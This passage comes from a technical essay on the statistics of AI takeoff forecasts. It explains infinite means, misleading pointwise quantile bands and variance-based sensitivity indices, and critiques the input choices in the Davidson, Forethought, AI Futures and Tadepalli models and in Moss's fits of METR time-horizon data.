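Li and colleagues prove that the average waiting time among the draws that explode is infinite whenever $r$ has a positive and continuous probability density at 1.

A draw takes longer than $t$ to explode if $1/(\varepsilon g)$ is greater than $t$, which means that $\varepsilon$ is between zero and $1/(gt)$. For large $t$ this is a thin slice of the distribution, and its probability is roughly its width times the density at zero, written $\pi(0)$:

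$$P(T^* > t \mid r > 1) \approx \frac{\pi(0)}{g\,P(r>1)} \cdot \frac{1}{t}$$

With the first interval, the constant in front of $1/t$ is 8.67 months, so the formula gives a 14.5% chance of waiting more than five years, close to the exact 15.0%. The chance only halves when the time doubles. If it fell exponentially, as it does for most waiting times, it would be almost zero after a few decades.

The mean of a waiting time is the area under the curve of $P(T^* > t)$. If the curve is $8.67/t$, the stretch from 10 to 100 years adds $8.67 \times \log 10$, or about 20 months, to the mean. Each later tenfold stretch adds the same amount, so the mean is infinite.

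A simulation will still produce an average, since each exploding draw has a finite date, but the average doesn't converge as the number of draws grows. Ten times as many draws will typically raise it by about 20 months, because the larger sample reaches further into the tail. Two teams with the same model and the same distribution could publish quite different averages because one ran a thousand draws and the other a million.

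The trend model with a normally distributed slope had the same defect, but the draws that caused it were rare. Such draws are common with the feedback law, where about a fifth of the draws from Li and colleagues' distribution have an $r$ between 0.9 and 1.1.

A modeller can get a finite mean by starting the distribution of $r$ at, say, 1.1. But this rules out slow explosions and failures to explode by assumption, and the mean then depends heavily on the lower limit chosen. The median over all draws and the share of draws that explode by a given date need no such limit, and the far tail barely affects them.

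### Randomness that lasts until the end

So far the only unknown has been $r$. Li and colleagues add process noise by having improvements arrive at random moments, but this doesn't move the threshold. Every run still explodes if $r$ is above 1 and none does otherwise, so process noise changes the date of the explosion but not the share of runs that never explode.

It also produces a much thinner tail. With $r$ known to be 1.386, the chance of a long wait falls exponentially with its length, and the mean wait is finite. The infinite mean comes entirely from parameter uncertainty near $r = 1$. When both kinds of uncertainty are present, the far tail is the same whether progress comes in large steps or small ones.

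The size of each improvement affects the chance of an early explosion. If each improvement raises software quality by 1%, the middle 90% of explosion dates runs from 15.5 to 17.9 months, and an explosion within a year is practically impossible. If each one doubles quality, the chance of an explosion within a year is 14%. If each one multiplies quality by ten, that chance is 20%, and the 90% range is 7 to 57 months.

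One might expect the forecast to sharpen as the blow-up approaches. In absolute terms it does. In relative terms, Li and colleagues prove that it never does, if every improvement has the same size and the parameters are known. Take improvements that double the quality. Each wait is on average 76% as long as the one before, so after any improvement the rest of the process is a copy of the whole process with every wait scaled down by the same factor. The mean and the standard deviation of the remaining time shrink together. Writing $m$ for the current expected wait and $q = 2^{-\varepsilon} = 0.763$,

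$$\text{mean remaining time} = \frac{m}{1-q} = 4.22\,m, \qquad \frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\text{mean}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{1+q}} = 0.37$$

At the start, $m$ is 4.5 months, the mean remaining time is 19 months, and the middle 90% of outcomes ranges from 9.7 to 31.9 months. Once $m$ has fallen to one month, the mean is 4.2 months and the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. In both cases, the upper end of the range is about 3.3 times the lower end.

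In the model, the expected wait for the next improvement does not depend on how long it has been since the last one. So each month without an improvement makes the forecast date a month later, and each improvement makes it earlier by $m$.

Suppose a government needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up. In the model, it has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The doubling time in this example is 4.5 months at the outset, so the government would already be too late.

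The result depends on the strong assumptions that improvements arrive independently and never make things worse, that waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and that $\varepsilon$ stays constant with no limits from compute or data. The modeller also has to decide what counts as one improvement. If an improvement consists of several successive stages of work, its waiting time will generally no longer be exponential, and the model changes. Li and colleagues offer these dates, too, as illustrations, not forecasts.

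The theorem also allows for learning about unknown parameters, since an observer who doesn't know $r$ can narrow it down by watching progress. Whether she learns it in time again depends on the size of the steps. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement arrive, knows the starting rate, and only has to tell steady growth from one specified degree of acceleration, with a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement is 1%, she needs 130 of them, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the blow-up. If each is a doubling, she needs nine, which take 17.3 months and leave less than two. A real observer would know less about the improvements, the starting rate and the acceleration, because she would see papers and product releases and would not know what rate of acceleration to look for, though she might have other evidence that the model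 leaves out.

### Average trajectories

Forecasters often want to show a whole curve of progress as well as a date. Averaging all the runs at each date, the obvious way to draw that curve, does not work for a feedback model.

When only $r$ is uncertain and is drawn from the first interval, about 25% of the runs have exploded by month 12. Their software quality is infinite, so the average over all runs is infinite too, although the median run has improved only elevenfold. A modeller can keep the average finite by capping quality, but then the average mostly reflects the cap. With a cap of a million times today's level, the average at month 12 is about 250,000 times today's level, and raising the cap to a billion raises the average to about 250 million.

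Averaging the logarithm of quality doesn't help, because the logarithm of infinity is still infinite. Process noise makes the problem slightly worse, because the random waits can be arbitrarily short, so there is some chance, however small, of an explosion before any given date. Li and colleagues point out that the average logarithm is then infinite at every moment after the start.

Another shortcut is to average the parameters and run the model once. The mean $r$ in this distribution is 1.30, which gives a smooth curve that blows up after 21.5 months. The model could actually produce this curve, but the curve doesn't show that a quarter of the draws never blow up. Its blow-up date is also neither the mean nor the median of the dates, since only 44% of draws have blown up by then.

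### Curves made of pointwise quantiles

Most published charts show a median line, rather than an average, inside a shaded band. The modeller calculates the median of all runs separately at each date and joins the points, then does the same with other quantiles to draw the edges of the band. Quantiles calculated separately at each date are called pointwise quantiles.

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, showed how misleading such a chart can be. They imagined an island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Every simulated outbreak has the same shape and peaks at more than 4,000 infections, but on different days. On any one day most of the outbreaks are not at their peak, so the pointwise band suggests a peak of 2,000 to 3,000. In one set of real forecasts of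 COVID-19 hospital admissions in Denmark, which the team helped to make, 67% of the simulated curves were above the 75th pointwise percentile on the day they peaked.

Pointwise quantiles are accurate if the runs never cross, because a run at the 75th percentile then stays there. Under the feedback law, runs don't cross when only $r$ is uncertain. They all start from the same quality and growth rate, and at any higher level of quality a run with a higher $r$ grows faster, so it stays ahead. The pointwise median is then the run with the median $r$.

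The runs start to cross once today's growth rate is uncertain as well. Consider three equally likely runs, all with a $\beta$ of 1.01:

- a fading run, with an initial doubling time of 3 months and an $r$ of 0.9
- a steady run, with a doubling time of 4.5 months and an $r$ of 1
- an accelerating run, with an initial doubling time of 6 months and an $r$ of 1.6, which blows up after 14.3 months

Their software quality, as a multiple of today's, develops as follows:

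| Month | Fading | Steady | Accelerating | Pointwise median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 20.6 | 11.5 |

The pointwise median follows the steady run for six and a half months, then the accelerating run until shortly after month 10, then the fading run. Its growth rate starts at 15% a month, jumps to 21%, climbs to 43% and drops abruptly to 19%. Under the feedback law, the growth rate either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant, so no values of $g$ and $r$ could produce this path.

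The pointwise median still gives correct median dates for single thresholds. Quality never falls in these runs, so a run is above a level at a given date exactly when it has already crossed that level. The median line reaches four times today's quality at month 8.1 and sixteen times at month 13.8, and these are the correct median dates for crossing those levels.

The three runs take 7.4, 9.0 and 3.5 months to climb from four to sixteen times, a median of 7.4 months. Subtracting the dates for the two thresholds gives 5.7 months instead. Nobody should use a pointwise chart to measure the length of a takeoff, because that length is a time between two thresholds.

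Process noise makes runs cross even when every parameter is known. In the model with random doublings, 5% of runs complete their first doubling within a week, and 5% explode within 9.7 months. The upper edge of a pointwise band passes through both points. But a run that completes its first doubling within a week still takes an expected 14.5 more months to explode, so the runs that lead early are mostly not the ones that explode first.

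Juul and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to rank whole curves by how central they are and shade the area that the most central half covers. The other is to decide which event matters and count the runs in which it happens. In the Danish case, the event could be at least 200 new patients a day for twenty days in a row. For a feedback model, it could be a tenfold speed-up within two years, or a climb from four to sixteen times today's quality in under six months. In the example above, the accelerating run makes that climb in 3.5 months and the other two take longer than six, so the event happens in one of the three runs.

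## Takeoff simulations and the inputs that drive their results

Since 2023, several forecasters have published takeoff simulations that repeatedly draw all their uncertain inputs at once and count how often some event happens. The simulations use nearly the same method, but their inputs, the ranges of those inputs and the links between them differ a great deal. A headline figure often depends mostly on one or two of these.

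### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, models the economy as it moves toward full automation. He starts from the amount of computation needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task people do for pay, using 2022 algorithms. His median estimate is about $10^{36}$ floating-point operations. Another input is how many times more computation this takes than training an AI that can do only 20% of those tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times. In the model, automation attracts investment and speeds up research, which leads to more automation. Takeoff is the period from 20% automation to 100%.

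As Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes, Epoch coded the model and ran it on 10,000 samples of the inputs. The results were:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of 20% automation | 2027.7 | 2038.3 | 2088.2 | 2046.5 |
| Year of 100% automation | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later | 2051.5 |
| Years between them | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 | 5.1 |

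The two median dates are five years apart, but the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, so subtracting the median dates gives the wrong duration, as does measuring it from a pointwise chart. The difference between the mean dates does match the mean takeoff length, to within rounding. But full automation comes after 2100 or never in 11% of the runs, so the mean date of 2051.5 can only be calculated by leaving those runs out or giving them an arbitrary date.

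A critic who read the code found a link between inputs that few users would notice. Let $T$ be the computation needed for full automation, and $G$ the ratio of $T$ to the computation needed for 20% automation. The model sets the requirement for 5% automation at $T/G^{1.36}$. Suppose a user decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than she thought, but doesn't change her mind about the easiest 20%. She has to multiply both $T$ and $G$ by 1,000 to keep $T/G$ fixed, which lowers the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of 12. Investors in the model start to take AI seriously once it automates 6% of tasks, so making the hardest tasks harder causes them to do so about two and a half years earlier.

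According to the critic, Davidson justifies the link by arguing that if tasks bunch together above 20%, we should expect them, other things equal, to bunch together below it too. That is reasonable, but anyone who varies $T$ and $G$ is assuming it, even if they think the two numbers are unrelated.

The critic also disputed one of Davidson's takeaways, that for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means an earlier arrival. This holds in the model if only $G$ changes, but not if the user also makes it harder to substitute AI for human researchers and removes the option of training a smaller AI and running it for longer. Real obstacles to automation might well change all three at once, so varying one input while holding the others fixed provides little evidence about their effect.

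The simulation's wide range turned out to be more useful than its median alone. With Davidson's settings, the model's original median date for full automation was about 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that updating the inputs moves the median about a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, which is around the 10th to 20th percentile of the original distribution.

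### Forethought's software-only simulation

Forethought's 2025 simulation begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company. It keeps compute constant from then on and leaves out investment, hardware progress and the wider economy. The output is the number of years of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, that occur in a single year.

Software improves in doublings. If one doubling takes a time $D_i$, the next takes

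$$D_{i+1} = D_i \times 2^{\,p\,(1/r_i - 1)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the amount of AI labour doubles, so it corresponds to $\lambda$ in the feedback law. The returns to research start at a sampled value of $r$ and fall by the same amount with each doubling, reaching zero when software is as good as it can get. No run can therefore go to infinity. There are four uncertain inputs:

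| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns to research, $r$ | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 | Uniform |

At least three years of progress fit into one year in 57% of draws, and at least ten years in 18%.

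All four distributions were set by judgment, with varying amounts of data behind them. For $r$, Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Adjustments for better capabilities and for improvements after initial training raised it to about 4. Later adjustments, including those for hardware described above, lowered it to 1.2, with bounds a factor of three on either side. For the distance to the limits, Forethought estimated that AI training would be two to six orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and that human learning is four to ten orders of magnitude short of the best possible.

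Adding the two lower limits and the two upper limits gives a range of 6 to 16. A uniform distribution over that range has a standard deviation of 2.9. If the two gaps were independent and uniform, their sum would have a standard deviation of only 2.1, because the gaps would rarely be both near their lower limits or both near their upper limits. Forethought regards this input as the shakiest, so the extra width may be welcome, but it results from adding the limits rather than from a deliberate allowance for doubt.

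#### How much the initial speed-up explains

The three-year figure depends surprisingly little on the feedback loop. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of recent AI progress and compute the other half. With compute frozen, software has to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of ordinary progress in one year. If the initial speed-up is at least six, steady progress at that pace is enough. Under a log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32, the probability of this is

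$$\frac{\log(32/6)}{\log(32/2)} \approx 60\%$$

The full simulation gives 57%, and removing the feedback loop would barely change this result. Some draws start too slowly to reach the mark but accelerate past it, while about as many start fast enough but slow down and fall short.

By contrast, the ten-year figure depends substantially on both acceleration and software's distance from its limits. It requires software to be at least ten factors of ten from those limits, which rules out 40% of draws. About three in ten of the remaining draws succeed, although only 17% of draws start at the required twenty times the old pace. Even within one simulation, the input that matters most depends on which event is being counted.

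The three-year figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, for which Forethought collected several estimates. Researchers who gave an overall answer implied a speed-up of 10, and their answers about separate sources of speed implied 28. A question about working with less compute led to 21, and a simple economic formula gave 15. Forethought chose a median of 8, below all four, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements. If the range were equally wide but centred on 15, the share of draws starting at six or more would rise from 60% to 83%. The conservative choice may well be right, but it lowers the result of the steady-pace calculation by more than 20 percentage points.

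#### What the draws assume about dependence

Forethought samples $r$ and $p$ independently and computes $\beta$ as $p/r$. It argues that the evidence concerns $r$, so a draw with a high $p$ should also have a high $\beta$. Sampling this way keeps the ridge in the joint distribution of the exponents.

The initial speed-up is harder to defend as an independent input. The economic formula that gives 15 replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The extra copies multiply the pace by $30^p$, which is 2.8 when $p$ is 0.3, and the faster thinking multiplies it by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5. At the upper limit of $p$, 0.6, the extra copies alone would multiply the pace by 7.7. A modeller who trusts this formula should therefore pair high values of $p$ with high initial speed-ups, but Forethought specifies no such link. With that link, the runs that start fastest would also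 be those whose pace changes most with each doubling, which would probably spread out the results.

With the median inputs, each early doubling takes 97% as long as the previous one. The figure is 76% in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, because the difference between the exponents there is 0.39 instead of 0.05. The acceleration with the median inputs ends a sixth of the way to the limits, when $r$ falls to 1.

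Forethought also tried two variants. Allowing for the time it takes to retrain each new AI changed the results by at most two percentage points. In the other variant, AI gradually speeds up research for five years before it can do everything, and the share of draws with ten years of progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%. To account for the earlier starting point, Forethought also raised the median $r$ from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits three factors of ten further away, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradual speedup.

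### The AI Futures Model

Both earlier simulations count events in a single kind of process, whereas the model that AI Futures Project released in December 2025 combines a trend with a feedback loop. It first extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate when AI becomes an "Automated Coder", able to replace an AI company's entire coding staff. It then tracks improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until AI outperforms the best human researchers. The last stage models progress from there to superintelligence.

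The trend depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, rather than on the calendar date. A slowdown in chip supply therefore delays the milestones, and automated research brings them forward. The model takes some of its parameters from data and the rest from intuition. Two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, each entered their own values. The same equations give a median date for the Automated Coder of late 2030 with Lifland's values and 2029 with Kokotajlo's.

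With Lifland's inputs, 26% of runs go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. The feedback loop through research taste explains only part of this. On its own, the loop accelerates if research taste doubles more often than research difficulty does, for a given amount of effective compute. The median rates are 0.248 for taste and 0.315 for difficulty. Their ratio, 0.79, corresponds to $r$, so at the median each doubling of research speed takes 21% longer than the one before. The loop accelerates in 38% of the runs. Some other runs still reach superintelligence fairly quickly because compute keeps growing and the automation of coding keeps helping, neither of which happens in Forethought's simulation after its starting point. The 38% here and Forethought's share of about 60% for $r$ above 1 measure different things.

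#### Linked inputs

AI Futures Project deliberately correlated some parameters, so that draws in which coding ability improves quickly tend to have fast improvement in research taste too. Some parameters also affect progress both before and after coding is automated. Short timelines and fast takeoffs are therefore correlated in the results. In 17% of all runs, the loop through research taste is at least as aggressive as in the median run of the group's previous model, built for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Among runs in which AI fully automates coding as early as 2027, the share is 35%.

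The start date of takeoff also affects its length. In the model, compute grows more slowly in later years, so a takeoff that starts late has less new compute to draw on. In the online version, two different changes to the trend each postpone the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040, and both lead to a takeoff of four years and two months. The trend's parameters thus affect the length of takeoff mainly by changing when it begins.

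Kokotajlo suspects that late takeoffs might be extremely fast rather than slow, because so much compute would have accumulated by then. If he is right, separate forecasts of the arrival date and the length of takeoff could each look sensible while their joint distribution was wrong. A government planning for an early and fast takeoff needs the joint distribution.

#### What the forecasts leave fixed

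The Automated Coder's date is very sensitive to one parameter, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon becomes. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, a purely exponential trend delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. The simulation gives that parameter a distribution, so the results reflect its uncertainty, but other conditions stay the same in every run. Data never become a separate bottleneck, because the model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. AI also never speeds up the design or production of chips, or the rest of the economy.

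Lifland adjusts the model's results using his own judgment to account for such omissions. He moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, because of possible data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. For takeoff he adjusted toward faster progress, raising the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because the model does not include an automated hardware industry. His published forecast therefore combines the simulation's results with his own adjustments, some of which are large.

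He has good reason to expect mistakes. With median inputs, the *AI 2027* model predicted the full automation of coding in January 2027, and the new model predicts it in December 2031. Only 9% of the new model's runs reach full automation before the old median. AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the five-year difference to revised parameters and about one to slower projected growth in compute and staff. The other three come from changes to how the model represents research, such as adding diminishing returns and experiment compute. Sampling more values of the old parameters could not have revealed this error.

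### Tadepalli's two conditions

The feedback law has one threshold, at $r = 1$. Tadepalli splits AI progress into capability and efficiency and gets a threshold for each. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of compute does on those tasks. He asks whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed.

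Each kind of progress fails without the other. If AI gets cheaper to run but takes over new tasks too slowly, the tasks that only people can do hold up all the rest. If it takes over new tasks without getting cheaper, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more work. In the long run the slower kind of progress sets the pace, so an explosion requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R}, \qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

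The efficiency returns $r_E$ compare the growth of efficiency, $g_\nu$, with the growth of research effort, $g_R$. The capability returns $r_C$ start from the growth of METR's time horizon, $g_h$, of which only a share $s$ comes from software rather than larger training runs. The index $k$ converts this growth into newly automated work, and $\sigma$ measures how easily progress on one research task makes up for a lack of progress on another. The growth rates are annual and continuously compounded.

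| Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth, $g_\nu$ | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| Growth of research effort, $g_R$ | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| Time-horizon growth, $g_h$ | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
| Software share, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| Task-length index, $k$ | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
| Substitution between tasks, $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

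The evidence for these inputs varies a lot in quality. The value of $g_h$ comes from METR's trend since 2023, and $g_R$ comes from staff numbers at AI companies. The parameter $k$ describes how research time is spread over short and long tasks. At the baseline of 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work, compared with 30% at the bottom of the range for $k$ and 73% at the top. The baseline is based on the 15 tasks in METR's suite that took people more than four hours and have measured times. Including tasks down to one hour gives 0.52, the bottom of the range. Nobody has estimated $\sigma$, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy.

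#### Why 49% of draws explode when both estimates pass

At the baseline values, the efficiency returns are 1.07 and the capability returns are 3.45. Both exceed 1, so a single run of the model at these values produces an explosion. Over 200,000 draws, the 95% range is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns, and only 49% of draws produce an explosion.

Most of the failures come from the efficiency condition. Its estimate of 1.07 is about a sixth of a standard deviation above the threshold on a log scale, so the condition holds in only 56% of draws. The capability condition holds in 85%. An explosion requires both conditions to hold in the same draw, which would happen in about 48% of draws (the product of the two shares) if the two ratios were independent. The actual figure is slightly higher because both ratios have $g_R$ in the denominator, so slow growth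 in research effort raises both.

Most of the draws that don't explode fail only the efficiency condition. These make up 37% of all draws, while 7% fail only the capability condition and 7% fail both. The median of each ratio is above 1, but the median of the smaller of the two ratios in each draw is 0.99. A forecaster who checked the conditions separately would find each more likely than not to hold, and could easily but wrongly conclude that an explosion was also more likely than not.

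Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data. This is questionable because faster progress in algorithms would tend to raise both efficiency growth and the software share. But dependence can't change the result much, because with the two conditions fixed at 56% and 85%, their overlap must be between 41% and 56%. A positive link would push it towards the upper end.

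The baseline for the capability returns is 3.45, but the median over the draws is 2.01. The distributions for $k$ and $\sigma$ are not centred on their baseline values: the median $k$ is 0.99 instead of 1.31, and the median $\sigma$ is 0.42 instead of 0.61. Putting the median of every input into the formula gives about 1.9. A modeller can therefore move the centre of the results by changing only the shape or limits of a distribution, while leaving every best guess unchanged.

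The 49% is the share of draws that explode when inputs are drawn from distributions Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. His model also omits the compute that researchers use for experiments. The top of the range for $g_R$, 1.15, comes from a measure of research effort by Ho and Whitfill that includes such compute. With $g_R$ fixed at that value and the other inputs unchanged, about 21% of draws would explode, compared with about 78% at the bottom of the range, 0.64.

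### Measuring which input matters

A modeller deciding what to study next needs to know which input contributes most to the uncertainty. Changing inputs one at a time gives a rough idea, but the answer depends on the values chosen for the others. Epoch AI describes its own ranking of the parameters in Davidson's 2023 model as "superficial".

Tadepalli uses a variance-based method that varies everything together. Let $Y$ be 1 for a draw that explodes and 0 for one that doesn't. If a share $q$ of draws explode, the variance of $Y$ is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 when $q$ is 49%. The first-order Sobol index of an input $x_i$ is

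$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\operatorname{E}[Y \mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

To calculate the index, an analyst fixes $x_i$ at a value drawn from its distribution, lets the other inputs vary, and records the share of draws that explode, then repeats this for more values of $x_i$. The index is the variance of those shares divided by the variance of $Y$. It equals the fraction of the variance of $Y$ that learning $x_i$ exactly would remove, on average.

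Efficiency growth has the largest index, at 45%. Learning its true value would reduce the variance of the forecast from 0.25 to about 0.14 on average, which is equivalent to moving the forecast from 49% to either 16% or 84%. Growth in research effort is next at 11%. The task-length index and the substitution parameter are at 2% each, the software share is at 1%, and time-horizon growth rounds to zero.

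The ranges explain the figure for efficiency growth. When $g_\nu$ is below 0.64, it is below every possible value of $g_R$, so the efficiency condition always fails. Nearly all of the slowest fifth of draws are below 0.64, and 0% of that fifth explode. In the fastest fifth, $g_\nu$ is above every possible $g_R$, so the efficiency condition is always met. There, 85% of draws explode, which is the share that meet the capability condition, so faster efficiency growth cannot raise it further.

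#### Why the shares don't add up to 100%

The six indices sum to 61%, not 100%, because some of the uncertainty disappears only when two or more inputs are known together. Suppose an explosion needs two independent conditions, each with an even chance. The chance of an explosion is one quarter, and the variance is 3/16. Learning whether the first condition holds changes that chance to either one half or zero. The variance of those two results is 1/16, so the first condition has an index of one third, and so does the second. The remaining third of the variance disappears only when both conditions are known, because each condition matters only if the other holds.

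The same thing happens in Tadepalli's model. Growth in research effort determines whether the efficiency condition is met when $g_\nu$ is 0.9, but makes no difference when $g_\nu$ is 0.4 or 2. Learning efficiency growth alone would remove 45% of the variance, and learning all five other inputs without it would remove 24%. Removing the remaining 31% would require learning efficiency growth together with some of the other inputs.

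The total-order index, an alternative measure, counts these interactions in full. It is the share of the variance that remains when every other input is known. From Tadepalli's figures, the index for efficiency growth is 100% minus 24%, or 76%. The first-order index suits a researcher who can run only one study and expects to learn nothing about the other inputs. The total-order index is better for deciding whether an input can safely be fixed at one value, because an input with a first-order index near zero might still matter through its interactions.

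#### How the shares depend on the chosen ranges

A Sobol index depends on the distributions the modeller chose, and giving an input a wider distribution raises its index. Halving the spread of efficiency growth on the log scale, with everything else unchanged, would cut its index from 45% to about 25%. The index for research effort would rise from 11% to about 28%, making research effort the most important input. The share of draws that explode would rise only from 49% to about 53%.

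The index for time-horizon growth can mislead in the opposite direction, by making an input that matters look unimportant. It rounds to zero partly because the input's range covers only the statistical error in METR's trend since 2023, not the choice of period. Using METR's slower trend for the whole period since 2019 would lower the share of exploding draws by ten percentage points, to about 39%.

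The distribution for efficiency growth also depends on an easily missed choice of weights. Tadepalli combines four estimates and gives half the weight to the one based on the falling cost of running AI. The last column below shows roughly what share of draws would explode if each estimate were used alone, with its own uncertainty where Tadepalli gives it.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth rate | Weight | Draws that explode |
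|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running AI at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 64% |
| Compute to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 58% |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 0.92 | 1/6 | 49% |
| Gains that don't depend on the scale of training | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0% |

Tadepalli averages the four growth rates and the four spreads and then draws from one log-normal distribution, although he calls this a linear pool. The lowest estimate is almost six standard deviations from the centre of that distribution, so in practice no draw comes near it. In a linear pool as defined earlier, a sixth of the draws would come from the lowest estimate, and none of those would explode. The other estimates would compensate, because the one with half the weight is above the average. The share of all draws that explode would therefore barely change, at about 50%, while the index for efficiency growth would rise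 to about 53%.

This supports Tadepalli's advice to measure efficiency progress better, and his headline share still holds after the change. But the index covers only what varies between draws, so any number the modeller fixes has an index of zero, and so do the equations, which are the same in every draw.

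## Uncertainty about the form of the model

To see how much a model's form matters, a forecaster has to fit several forms to the same data and compare their predictions. Moss (2026) did this with METR's time horizons in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*.

### Four growth shapes fitted to one dataset

Moss used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. Each student has an ability, each exam question has a difficulty, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them. Here the AIs are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. In outline, for task $i$ and AI $j$:

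$$p_{ij} = \sigma\big(\gamma_i(\theta_j - d_i)\big), \qquad d_i = \kappa + \rho\log\tau_i + u_i, \qquad \theta_j = f(t_j) + v_j$$

The AI's ability is $\theta_j$, the task's difficulty is $d_i$, and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the time $\tau_i$ that humans take, but the random term $u_i$ lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Ability follows a growth curve $f$ in the release date $t_j$, and $v_j$ allows an AI to be better or worse than the curve predicts for its release date. This model estimates everything together, whereas METR fits the horizons first and then the trend.

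Moss tried four shapes for $f$. A straight line makes the time horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic makes it grow faster than that, a power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off at some maximum ability. The table gives the mean dates at which three of these shapes reach 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals. AI Futures Project has used 125 years as a threshold for its Automated Coder.

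| Shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |

The saturating curve is missing because it almost never reaches either threshold. The linear and quadratic mean dates are 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one. Each interval for the 125-year threshold reflects only uncertainty about the parameters of its own curve, and the quadratic's mean date falls a year and a half outside the linear interval.

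All the intervals are too narrow, as Moss points out, because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

### Why the fit to past data doesn't settle the shape

Moss compared the four shapes by their expected log predictive density, or ELPD. To estimate it, an analyst leaves out one result, asks what probability the model would give it after fitting the rest, and repeats this for every result:

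$$\text{ELPD} = \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid y_{-n})$$

Here $y_n$ is the left-out result and $y_{-n}$ is everything else. A higher score is better. The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, and Moss considers the fits equally good.

This test usually leaves out one task result at a time, in which case the prediction depends little on the growth curve. The same AI's results on all the other tasks already determine its ability $\theta_j$ quite well, whatever the shape of $f$. Four curves could therefore score almost equally even if some of them would predict next year's AIs badly. A more relevant test would hide the results of every AI released after some date and measure how well each curve predicts them.

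Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis had left out the older AIs, though METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period well. Moss then refitted all four shapes to the combined data from METR's old and new suites. The scores were even closer than before, within about 3 points of each other.

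The longer record did not distinguish between the shapes on this score, but it did show a visible kink around mid-2024 that no single smooth curve follows well. Moss would have liked to try two straight lines joined at a breakpoint, but did not, because the models take a long time to run. Moss also doubts that the early AIs tell us much about future growth. Someone who shares that doubt has little reason to prefer the straight line because of its fit to 2019.

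Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about it. A forecaster could still publish a 95% credible interval for that date, but it would almost entirely reflect the forecaster's prior.

#### Spread in difficulty at one task length

The random term $u_i$ raises a separate question of form, about how success falls as tasks get longer. In Moss's fit, one standard deviation of extra difficulty is equivalent to making a task 4.7 times longer. An "80% horizon" can then mean two things. It can be the length at which an AI has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. The second probability is an average over the spread:

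$$P_j(\tau) = \int \sigma\big(\gamma(\theta_j - \kappa - \rho\log\tau - u)\big)\,\phi(u)\,du$$

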